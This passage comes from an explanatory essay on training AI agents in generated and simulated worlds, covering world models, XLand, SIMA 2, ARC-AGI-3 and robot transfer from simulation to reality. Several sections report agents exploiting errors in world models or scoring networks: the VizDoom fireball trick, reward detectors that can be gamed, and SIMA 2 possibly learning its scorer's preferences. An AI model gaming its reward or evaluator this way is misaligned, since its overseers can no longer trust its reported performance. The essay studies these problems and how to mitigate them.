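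Dreamer 4's world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when Hafner and colleagues gave it the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings. It could learn the rest from unlabelled video, which is encouraging for robotics, where action labels are scarce.

### How agents exploit a generated world

An agent in training looks for whatever earns the most reward in the world it has, including that world's mistakes. For a policy π, its expected return in the generated world is

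J_gen(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where J_real is the return that the same policy would earn in the world being copied, and e is the error in the generated world's estimate. Training tries to raise J_gen. It can do so by making the policy better or by finding situations in which the error is large and favourable. A world model that is accurate on average gives little protection, because the agent may seek out the few places where it is wrong.

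An agent trained in a generated world can learn to exploit the model's errors. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found this in *World Models* (2018), the paper that Google credits with popularising the term. They trained a world model on a level of VizDoom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, then trained an agent inside the model. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the generated monsters from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move so that the fireball disappeared, but neither trick worked in the real game.

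Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the generated world less predictable. Their model predicted a range of possible outcomes, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly it chose among them. The scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived, with a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the generated world | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
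| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the generated monsters never fired. The agent scored almost perfectly in that world but did no better in the real game than random button presses, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the generated world was harder than the real one, and the agent's tricks no longer worked reliably, so it had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the world too difficult to learn in. Researchers could find the best setting only by testing agents in the real game, which is easy with VizDoom but much harder when the real environment is a hospital or a factory.

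A world model's errors can harm an agent's performance even when the agent doesn't exploit them. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a network that plans by generating pictures of what its moves will do. In one test it saw the real game only once every five moves. With its own predicted pictures, it succeeded in 37 per cent of Pacman games. When the researchers replaced the predictions with true pictures of the same moves, success rose to 81 per cent, close to the 84 per cent it achieved when it saw the real game after every move. Nearly all the drop from 84 to 37 per cent therefore came from bad predictions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, true pictures raised success only from 40 to 43 per cent. Much of the difference is probably because Pacman's ghosts move on their own, whereas nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player pushes it.

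Developers can limit the damage in several ways. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4 for straying far from how people play, which kept it in situations that the world model had seen. But this also makes the agent less likely to discover a strategy that no person has used. Odyssey's PROWL-1 corrects the errors by retraining, but that requires access to the original game to show what should have happened.

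Rewards are also harder to define in a generated world. A game engine can check its record to see whether the player has a diamond. A generated world has only pictures, so another network usually has to detect success from them, and the agent can learn to exploit that network's errors too. These errors are harder to fix than bugs in an ordinary game engine, where a programmer can usually correct the faulty rule, because a neural network has no single rule to correct.

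### The new costs

Generated worlds greatly reduce the labour that earlier estimates counted. OpenAI paid its Minecraft players $20 an hour, so the recordings behind Dreamer 4 cost about $50,000, a thousandth of the $50 million estimate for building Minecraft. But the players could make those recordings only because Minecraft already existed. Dreamer 4 produced an imperfect copy of a handmade world that people still had to build first.

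Models such as Genie are more useful in this respect, because they can combine what they learned from many sources into places that nobody has built. They still depend on what people have recorded, and Lee's objection about data applies to them directly. There are many videos of streets and kitchens but few of rare accidents, and video does not show how heavy or hot things are. Some of the recordings come from conventional simulators. Fang and colleagues collected 100,000 of the 330,000 clips in their dataset from 18 environments in four simulators of outdoor city scenes.

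Running costs rise instead of falling. Dreamer 4's world model generates 21 frames per second on one H100, a data-centre chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sempere's figure for the real Minecraft was 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so the ratio is

10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹¹) = 2,000

The ratio is rough because both figures are the hardware's top speeds, not measurements of the work done, but it is large enough to change the earlier comparison between the agent and its world. For an agent with a human-sized brain, a private copy of the real Minecraft added only 0.05 per cent to the computing power needed, whereas a copy generated in this way would double it.

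Sharing computation between the agent and the world model can reduce the total needed. In Dreamer 4 the two are largely one network, so much of the computation serves both. Training can also use compressed frames instead of drawing each one in full. And a neural network of a given size needs about as much computation for a waterfall as for an empty room, whereas a physics engine needs far more for the waterfall. For scenes full of liquids, cloth and smoke, a generated world could therefore become the option that needs less computation, if its errors are small enough.

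Genie 3 is also slow. At 24 frames per second, a single copy would take about 16 months to produce a billion frames, three times as long as SPEAR. It produces about 22 million pixels per second, a tenth of Habitat's rate. Researchers can run many copies at once, but each needs its own share of expensive hardware. If Genie 4's sessions last a minute, a billion frames at the same rate would take almost 700,000 sessions, each too short for a complete search for a diamond.

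The next systems may bring back part of the game engine. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) reports that Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects hybrids in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulated world. Code could keep track of the milk and its temperature, and the neural network would only have to show them. An AI model would do the programming that Minecraft's developers did by hand, but someone would still have to decide which facts about the world the code should track.

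## Whether richer worlds produce more general abilities

Supporters of richer worlds expect agents trained in them to cope better with tasks they have never practised. Researchers can check this by testing agents on tasks withheld from training. Ideally they would also change one feature of the world at a time, such as its graphics or the number of objects, but large projects tend to change the world, the network and the amount of training together.

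### The same task on a board and in a room

Hill and colleagues came close to this ideal when they compared their bedroom with their nine-by-nine board. They tested whether an agent can combine words it knows in ways it has never practised. During training, the agent lifted ten objects but put only three of them on the bed. They then told it to put the other seven on the bed, which it had never done.

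They trained five agents in each version of the world, starting each one from different random weights.

| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Board, seen whole from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Board, seen from the agent's position | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Most of the apparent advantage of realism came from the agent's viewpoint. Agents did much better on new combinations in the room than on the flat board, as the first and last rows show. For the middle row, Hill and colleagues kept the flat board but gave the agent a five-by-five view that moved with it, so that it always saw itself in the centre. This closed 0.20 of the 0.23 gap. The remaining 0.03 is small compared with the variation between agents, which had a standard deviation of 0.14 on the board and 0.06 in the room.

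A moving view probably helps because it makes similar situations look alike. When the agent stands just to the right of the bed, the bed appears in the same part of the picture wherever they are on the board, whereas the same situation seen from above looks different in every corner. Hill and colleagues also checked whether agents did better because the smaller view hid part of the board and forced them to remember more. That doesn't seem to be the reason, because agents with a moving view large enough to show the whole board reached an accuracy of 0.64.

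Moving around also helped in another experiment, where an agent that walked up to objects recognised new combinations of colour and shape with an accuracy of 1.00. A network of nearly the same design, trained on single still pictures, reached 0.80. The agent saw each object from many angles and distances, which worked like extra training data. A three-dimensional world provides these views automatically, even if its graphics are crude.

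The number of different objects in the world also mattered. Hill and colleagues placed two objects in the room and told the agent to find one of them, or to find something that was "not a box". They gave it negative instructions about 6, 40 or 100 objects during training, then tested it on eight others.

| Words in negative instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|
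| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Agents trained on six words did worse than guessing, which would score about 0.50. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. Agents trained on 100 words made more mistakes on what they had practised but understood "not" much better. The room's physics and graphics style were the same throughout.

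The putting task shows a similar effect. Agents in the room practised putting three objects on the bed, but in an earlier version they practised putting about twenty on the bed or a tray, and their accuracy with new objects was higher, at above 0.90. The two versions differ in other ways, but the extra objects seem to have helped at least as much as the change from a board to a room.

Hill and colleagues suggest that strong generalisation may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that agents benefit from a consistent viewpoint, varied views and many different objects. A designer can provide much of this without making the world realistic. The experiments also used small networks that learned every word from scratch, whereas an agent built on a language model can already interpret "not".

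### Variety of tasks in a plain world

DeepMind took variety much further in 2021 with XLand, a three-dimensional world made of coloured floors, walls and ramps. Its loose objects are cubes, balls, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe how a program combines these few parts into an enormous number of tasks. Each task has a layout, one or more players and a goal for each player. Goals join simple relations with "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, for example, the two goals are

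seeker: see(me, opponent)

hider: not see(opponent, me)

These rules allow more than 10³⁷ different games for two players. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that training covered 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the final generation had 200 billion steps of experience. A round lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so this amounts to about 850 years of play.

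The agents' performance depended on the difficulty of their training tasks as well as the variety. Like POET, the training program selected tasks of medium difficulty. It had the agent try each task ten times and kept the task if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably did better than random actions. When Stooke and colleagues switched this selection off, the score that agents exceeded on 90 per cent of the test tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

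The final agent earned some reward on every test task that was possible for a person, but one successful step out of 900 was enough to count. The games that the researchers designed by hand are more informative. The agent could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having practised either. In another test, its target stood on a high platform with no ramp, a situation it had never met in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the platform, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. DeepMind notes that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

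The agent could not build the several ramps needed to climb more than one floor. When a chasm lay between it and its target, it fell in and stayed there, because no training world had contained a pit without an exit.

Stooke and colleagues also gave agents 100 million steps of practice on individual hand-designed tasks. Agents with no earlier training reached about 9 per cent of a generous upper limit on the score. The XLand agent scored 39 per cent before any practice and 77 per cent after it. The practice took half an hour of computing but equalled about 150 days of play at normal speed, so the result doesn't show that the agent learned as quickly as a person.

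Shah, who had joined DeepMind by then, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that, in his own view, agents generalise mainly along the dimensions that varied in training. An agent that has only walked to yellow pyramids may fail with a blue one, but an agent that has seen six colours will probably manage a seventh. XLand varied its layouts and goals, so its agents could handle new layouts and new goals of the same type. Shah predicted that they would fail almost anywhere outside XLand and rejected the idea that they had learned general strategies for solving problems.

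The XLand results show that a plain world can produce broad competence within a family of tasks. They do not refute the hard paths hypothesis, because the tests took place inside XLand and the hypothesis concerns abilities that extend much further.

### Complexity that comes from other agents

OpenAI tested a small version of Christiano's idea that complexity can come from other creatures. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put a team of hiders and a team of seekers in an arena with walls, a few movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a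 ramp.

Graphics played no part in the training, because the agents received the positions and speeds of visible objects instead of pictures. Their strategies developed in six stages:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million rounds, hiders pushed boxes together to make shelters and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
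4. About 10 million rounds later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million rounds in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building a shelter.

Each strategy made a new problem for the other team, so learning went on much longer than it would have against a fixed opponent. Baker and colleagues had expected it to end at the fourth stage, but a fifth emerged because a quirk of the simulated physics let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. They doubt that this arena could produce anything beyond the sixth stage. This agrees with Suarez and colleagues' finding in Neural MMO that competition magnified what the world already offered.

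Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills helped with other tasks. They gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks that used the same bodies and kinds of objects. For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch and agents that had previously been rewarded for exploring.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
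| Lock four boxes in an order they must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left and right | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a post | Same final score as new agents, but slower to learn |

The last result is surprising because the hide-and-seek agents had spent hundreds of millions of rounds in a game that rewarded building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the networks had stored the skill in a form too closely tied to the original game to reuse. The differences on the other tasks were small, and most of the tests had only three repetitions.

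XLand's agents adapted to new tasks much more readily than the hide-and-seek agents. Shah attributes this to variety, since hide-and-seek had a single pair of goals and fewer than ten strategies emerged. The amount of experience was not very different, as hide-and-seek's 380 million rounds of 240 steps come to about 90 billion steps. But the two projects used different networks and different tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the variety of goals.

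### SIMA 2 and what it owes to Gemini

The agents in XLand and hide-and-seek started from untrained networks. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general model for text and images. The agent sees the same picture as a human player and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Goat Simulator 3 and the space game No Man's Sky (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

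The team first trained the model on recordings of people playing and the instructions they were following. It mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so the model would not forget how to reason and converse. It also used a smaller set of recordings to which a larger Gemini model had added thoughts and dialogue. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success it could verify.

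In the games it had trained on, the agent SIMA 2 completed tasks about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It was weaker at fighting and gathering resources. Time limits, some as short as three seconds, affected the comparison with people, who did better without them.

The SIMA Team also tested both agents in two games that neither had trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. SIMA 1 completed only two of 50 kinds of Minecraft task even once, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

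Those human figures come from first attempts only. The SIMA Team found that people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners. SIMA 2 has only a short memory of its recent actions, so a similar success rate on the first attempt does not mean that it learns as fast. The team also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time and the agents by exploring badly.

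Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as saying that playing in real time from pictures alone is "hard mode".

SIMA 2 combines a language model with training in games, and comparing it with agents that lacked one of the two gives some idea of what each contributed. Without any game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 per cent. Gemini's training had covered a great deal about things like campfires and axes, but it could hardly operate a character. SIMA 1, which had trained on most of the same games but had no language model behind it, could operate a character in familiar games but do very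 little in new ones.

Gemini probably accounts for most of SIMA 2's advantage in new games, because the training worlds had changed little since SIMA 1, although the training methods and data had also changed. Some of SIMA 2's abilities can only have come from Gemini. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. Minecraft also favours a model trained on the internet, where people have described the game in detail. ASKA is a fairer test because it first went on sale in June 2024.

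Game training was still essential, but these comparisons don't show whether the games had to be rich. To find out, researchers could train the same Gemini model on an equal amount of play in plainer worlds, or in one world instead of ten.

After the training, the model also scored lower than the original Gemini model, by 8 per cent on a coding test, 15 per cent on a mathematics test and 20 per cent on a science test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and similar training has destroyed other models' ability to converse. But if practice in rich worlds strengthened general reasoning, one might expect at least some of these scores to rise.

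### Learning without human players

SIMA 2 can also improve without new recordings of people. One Gemini model suggests tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. At first the agent reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

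The same kind of scorer both trained the agent and measured its progress, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what the scorer rated highly. In a separate, more convincing test, a person guided the agent through the early part of ASKA after it had practised on tasks that Gemini chose. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2.

The team repeated the procedure in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks.

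This is direct evidence that practice in realistic generated worlds can improve performance in different-looking ones. However, most of the tasks involved walking to something, Genie 3 produced both sets of scenes, and a Gemini model did the scoring. A control group that practised in plain scenes would show whether realism helped or whether any practice at finding things would have worked as well.

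### Hard games with almost nothing to look at

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests general ability in worlds that are as plain as possible. Its 135 small games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, with no words, numbers or recognisable objects. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and isn't told the rules or the goal. The foundation first built the games in Unity but found it too heavy and slow, so it wrote its own engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them.

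The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does, so it counts the actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

up to a small bonus for beating the person. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have discovered earlier. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and failed all the others would score 6.7 per cent.

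Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they played it. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means only that each game can be solved by some people.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any general-purpose model, at 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores are a starting point rather than a measure of AI at the end of 2026. Specialised systems had already done better on a six-game preview. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner, which used reinforcement learning, scored 12.58 per cent, and that more than 1,200 people took part and succeeded in most of their games.

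Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and play well once people had supplied a suitable strategy, so difficulty reading the grid doesn't fully explain the low scores. When researchers ran the model inside a program containing strategies they had worked out from a few public games, its score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game it stayed at 0, so the strategies didn't carry over to every game.

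These games show that a world can require exploration, planning and quick learning without looking like anything real. The foundation is wary of assuming that training in such worlds would produce those abilities more generally. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, much as DeepMind did with XLand, and the model might then score well without being any better at unfamiliar problems elsewhere. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, a Gemini model used the number code that those puzzles assign to colours, although the instructions did not mention it.

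To make this harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the games hidden and makes them deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which are also easier. Most outside researchers have access only to the public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on all 25, which have 183 levels in total. The foundation does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because developers can study those games in advance.

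## Whether realistic simulation carries over to the real world

The agents in XLand, hide-and-seek and ARC-AGI-3 never left their virtual worlds. Realism has its most obvious appeal for robots trained in simulation, because they have to work in the real world. If a simulator matched reality exactly, a policy would earn the same return in both, and there would be no simulation-to-reality gap. It seems natural that making a simulator more realistic should always narrow the gap.

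That conclusion holds for a perfect simulator but not necessarily for an improved one. Roboticists want a high return in the real world, and narrowing the gap between simulated and real returns is only one way to get it. Extra detail can narrow the gap but slow the simulator so much that the policy learns less. If the policy's return in simulation falls by more than the gap narrows, it does worse in the real world. Extra detail can also widen the gap if the simulator gets it slightly wrong and the policy learns to rely on the error.

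### Robots that walked and robots that teleported

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, varied the physics to see which effect is stronger. Their robots had to reach a point up to 30 metres away in an unfamiliar building, with a depth camera but no map. They trained policies in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, for three four-legged robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot.

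In every version, a neural network used a depth image to set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds once a second. In the simple version, the simulator calculated where the robot would be a second later and put it there, unless something was in the way. In the detailed version, a walking controller turned the speeds into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator computed the robot's movements and its contact with the floor 240 times a second.

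The policies trained with teleporting usually did better even in tests with full physics, which their training had not included. In one such test, AlienGo policies from Habitat succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time after simple training and 45.4 per cent after detailed training.

Truong and colleagues then tried the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby with sofas, tables and bookshelves. They ran three separately trained copies of each policy on five routes, and repeated the routes in a simulated copy of the lobby. Path efficiency in the table is the average of

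S · l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance the robot travelled. A near-collision means coming within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success in simulated lobby | Success in real lobby | Real path efficiency | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, teleporting | 93% | 100% | 83% | 3 |
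| Habitat, full physics | 60% | 40% | 28% | 41 |
| iGibson, full physics | 20% | 67% | 47% | 13 |

An illustration in the paper gives 20 to 60 per cent for the physics-trained policies, which matches their results in the simulated lobby, but their real results were 40 and 67 per cent. The simulated lobby predicted these policies' real results poorly and even ranked them in the wrong order. Fifteen runs per policy is a small sample, but the difference between 100 and 40 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

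### Wrong physics and lost experience

One cause was overfitting to inaccurate physics. An A1 policy trained with full physics in Habitat succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time when tested with full physics there, but only 22.3 per cent of the time in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The simulated Spot also had to use a different walking controller from the real robot, because Boston Dynamics does not publish its own. The substitute could be unstable at high speed, so the policies learned to command low speeds that the real robot did not need. The experiment therefore compares simple motion with detailed but inaccurate physics, and does not show how a policy would perform with an accurate model of Spot's legs.

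The other cause was speed. With the A1 in Habitat, the simple version produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed version produced 50 million in seven days on the same hardware. That is ten times the data in 2.3 times less time, so the ratio of throughput is

(500 million ÷ 3 days) ÷ (50 million ÷ 7 days) ≈ 23

Each step represents one second of walking, so one policy trained on the equivalent of nearly 16 years of walking and the other on about 19 months. The policy with more training succeeded 12 percentage points more often, even in tests with full physics.

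Truong and colleagues think this difference in experience largely explains the result. However, they trained both policies until neither was improving, so it is not obvious that ten times as many steps would have made the one with full physics succeed. The detailed world may simply have been harder to learn in.

A little realism did help when it came from measurements of the robot. The researchers recorded 6,000 differences between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, then added random errors of the same size to the teleporting. Path efficiency rose from 83 to as much as 89 per cent. Adding these errors took almost no computing power, because the simulation still modelled only the robot's overall movement, not its legs.

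Training with simplified motion prepares an agent less well to control a robot that can fall over. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a humanoid that follows written directions through scanned houses. The success rate of existing agents, trained with idealised motion, dropped by about a third when they had to steer a walking body. The researchers then trained the same type of network on routes collected either with or without walking physics. In unfamiliar houses, the walking humanoid succeeded in 18.8 per cent of attempts after training with the physics, compared with 13.5 per cent after training without it. Training with the physics also reduced falls from 25.7 to 18.6 per cent of attempts.

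These tests took place entirely in simulation and used the same walking controller in training and testing, so the physics the agents learned was sure to match the physics they were tested on, unlike with the real Spot. The slow physics also did less harm because the agents learned from a fixed set of routes instead of hundreds of millions of steps of trial and error. Walking physics can evidently help navigation if it matches the robot and there is enough time to run it.

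### Realistic homes

Making simulated buildings more realistic has a better record than making simulated legs more realistic. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced 211 virtual houses, mostly recreations of real homes, with furniture that professional artists usually modelled on specific products. An average HSSD house contains 330 objects, about as many as a scanned real home, while a house from ProcTHOR, the program that assembles interiors automatically, contains 75. The combinations of objects found near each other are also closer to those in real homes. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, HSSD scores 0.40 and ProcTHOR 0.14.

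The researchers trained agents to find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet, then tested them without further training in two collections of scanned buildings.

| Training houses | Success in HM3D scans | Success in Matterport3D scans |
|---|---|---|
| 122 from ProcTHOR | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 from ProcTHOR | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 122 from HSSD | 19.2% | 14.4% |

Training agents in 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses raised their performance in the HM3D scans by about three percentage points, while replacing the original 122 ProcTHOR houses with 122 HSSD houses raised it by about ten. Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 ProcTHOR houses to match HSSD in floor area, so size does not explain the difference. They could not separate the effects of better images, more natural layouts and more clutter. HSSD also has 18,656 different objects, compared with 1,547 in ProcTHOR, and Hill and colleagues'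 experiments suggest that variety helps even in a crude world.

The "real" homes in this study were scans inside a simulator, with no physical robot. The advantage also disappeared after the agents practised in HM3D scans, with both groups reaching about 48 per cent. Careful modelling therefore helps most when an agent has not practised in the kind of place where it will work.

This result is compatible with Truong and colleagues' because the two studies varied different things. Truong and colleagues changed how the robot moved but trained all their policies in scans of real interiors. Khanna and colleagues changed what the agent saw and where objects were placed, but their agent had no legs and moved 25 centimetres at a time. In both studies, the best results came from combining realistic buildings with simple movement.

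The two kinds of realism also need different amounts of computation. An artist models a sofa once, whereas a simulator has to compute the contact between foot and floor at every step. Detailed houses take longer to draw, but some of the slowdown that seems to come from realism is due to inefficient software, and developers can recover much of the speed. Khanna and colleagues compressed ProcTHOR's smaller houses and moved them to Habitat, where they ran at about 59,000 frames per second on eight graphics processors. The original simulator reached about 8,600, on processors with more memory.

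### Copies of real places

Scanning a building usually requires special cameras, but a phone can now do much of the scanning. For *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), Chhablani, Ye and colleagues filmed university rooms with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each. They made one virtual copy of each room with the phone app Polycam and another with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

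They tested their agents on a wheeled robot in a real lounge. The robot saw a photograph of its goal and had to stop within a metre of it. Each policy had ten attempts.

| Earlier training | No practice in a copy of the lounge | Practice in the Polycam copy | Practice in the splatting copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 scanned buildings | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 134 HSSD houses | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
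| None | not applicable | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The HSSD houses had done very well against ProcTHOR, but the robot did much worse after training in them than after training in scans. There were also six times as many scans, which may explain part of the gap. The last row comes closest to testing visual realism, because both copies show the same room. Chhablani and colleagues attribute the difference to Polycam's use of the original photographs, which preserved more visual detail. With ten attempts each, a difference of one or two successes could easily be due to chance.

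Practice in a copy of the test room also gives an agent familiarity as well as realism. Agents trained on HM3D, a set of scans of real buildings, kept improving in other HM3D scans as training continued, but after about 400 million steps they stopped improving in the university rooms or got worse. HM3D consists mainly of homes, which differ from a university lounge. A training world has to resemble the place where the robot will work, and a very realistic flat may not.

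Researchers can cover more kinds of places by copying far more of them. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Image2Sim*, turned existing images and videos into 19,936 virtual scenes. Image2Sim builds a three-dimensional model of each scene and uses it to detect collisions, whereas most generated worlds have no lasting record of where the walls are. A neural network fills the holes in the pictures. The system draws around 40 panoramic images a second on one consumer graphics card.

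The researchers produced more than ten million training examples this way. As they increased the amount of data, the agent's success rate at following directions through unfamiliar scanned buildings rose from 46.1 to 66.3 per cent. The test took place in Habitat, and the agent slightly outperformed the best agents trained there, although it had never trained there itself. In a real, home-like setting, it followed step-by-step directions in 11 of 20 attempts, against 8 for each of two rival systems. When the instructions described only the goal, it succeeded in 9 of 20, against 5 for the better rival.

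Scale seems to have helped Image2Sim much more than it helped ProcTHOR. A likely reason is that each new ProcTHOR house rearranges the same stock of objects, while a new recording usually adds a place with different contents. But the number of routes and instructions grew along with the number of scenes, so the experiment does not show how much the scenes contributed. The rival systems also differed in both design and training data. Image2Sim has no movable objects or detailed contact physics, which is acceptable for navigation but means agents can't practice opening a drawer.

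### Rehearsing on a map of places

*Plan in Sandbox, Navigate in Open Worlds* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2026) simplified movement further than Truong and colleagues had. Its system, SAGE, reduces realistic virtual interiors to a network of places that an agent can reach without hitting anything. A path-finding program picks a route, and a model that understands images and text writes a question about what is at the end of it. Another model of this kind then practises choosing which view to follow at each point. An ordinary route planner moves the robot to the chosen place, so the model never learns to control wheels or legs.

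After this practice, a small model's score for exploring scanned buildings and answering questions about them rose from 43.5 to 53.2 out of 100. A larger language model graded the answers. On a separate test of finding objects, the success rate rose from 49.2 to 56.7 per cent. The researchers also had a physical robot answer questions and find objects indoors.

Shen and colleagues present SAGE as an alternative to photorealistic simulation. It simplifies movement, but its agent still learns from images of realistic interiors. Their results show that this simplified training works, but not that it works better than training in a full simulator, because they did not train the same model in one. Training on both of their collections of interiors gave better results than training on either one alone.

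### Handling objects

A route planner cannot handle the contact involved in picking things up. Truong and colleagues exclude skilled handling from their argument and say that it needs accurate simulators. *PhyVisGen* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by comparing the shape of a real soft gripper with simulated versions while the gripper handled a beaker, a flask and a dish. Isaac Sim, a widely used simulator, reproduced the gripper's bending much less accurately than the paper's own specialised simulator.

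The most extensive recent comparison, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless found that physics mattered less than one might expect. The researchers ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. The tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and placing two bottles. For each task and version of the training, the robot learned from 100 simulated demonstrations, with no real-world practice.

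The researchers first varied parts of the simulated scene at random, so that the real scene might look to the robot like one more variation. The averages below weight the five tasks equally.

| What varied in training | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Wall and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
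| All five | 38% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. A robot trained with only one table height can memorise how far to reach, but with many heights it has to work out the distance from the picture. A change in camera height can also hurt navigation. In Wang, Xia and colleagues' simulator, an agent trained with a higher camera succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a four-legged robot whose camera was half a metre from the floor, compared with 17.0 per cent for an agent trained on that robot's own views.

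Jin and colleagues also varied the realism of the simulator. Better lighting and shadows improved success in the real world, but most of the benefit came from the step from low to medium quality. *HyperSim* (2026) likewise reports that photorealistic backgrounds improved the handling of real objects by up to 10 per cent. Jin and colleagues also compared normal physics with extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness. Normal physics gave better results, but it helped less than good graphics did.

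Contact physics can still matter. The robot learned by copying demonstrations of arm movements, and a bowl can be set down in roughly the right place even if the simulated friction is wrong. Tasks such as turning a slippery object in the fingers would be a harder test. In the experiments on varied scenes, success with the hammer, which has to be held firmly and aimed, never exceeded 12 per cent.

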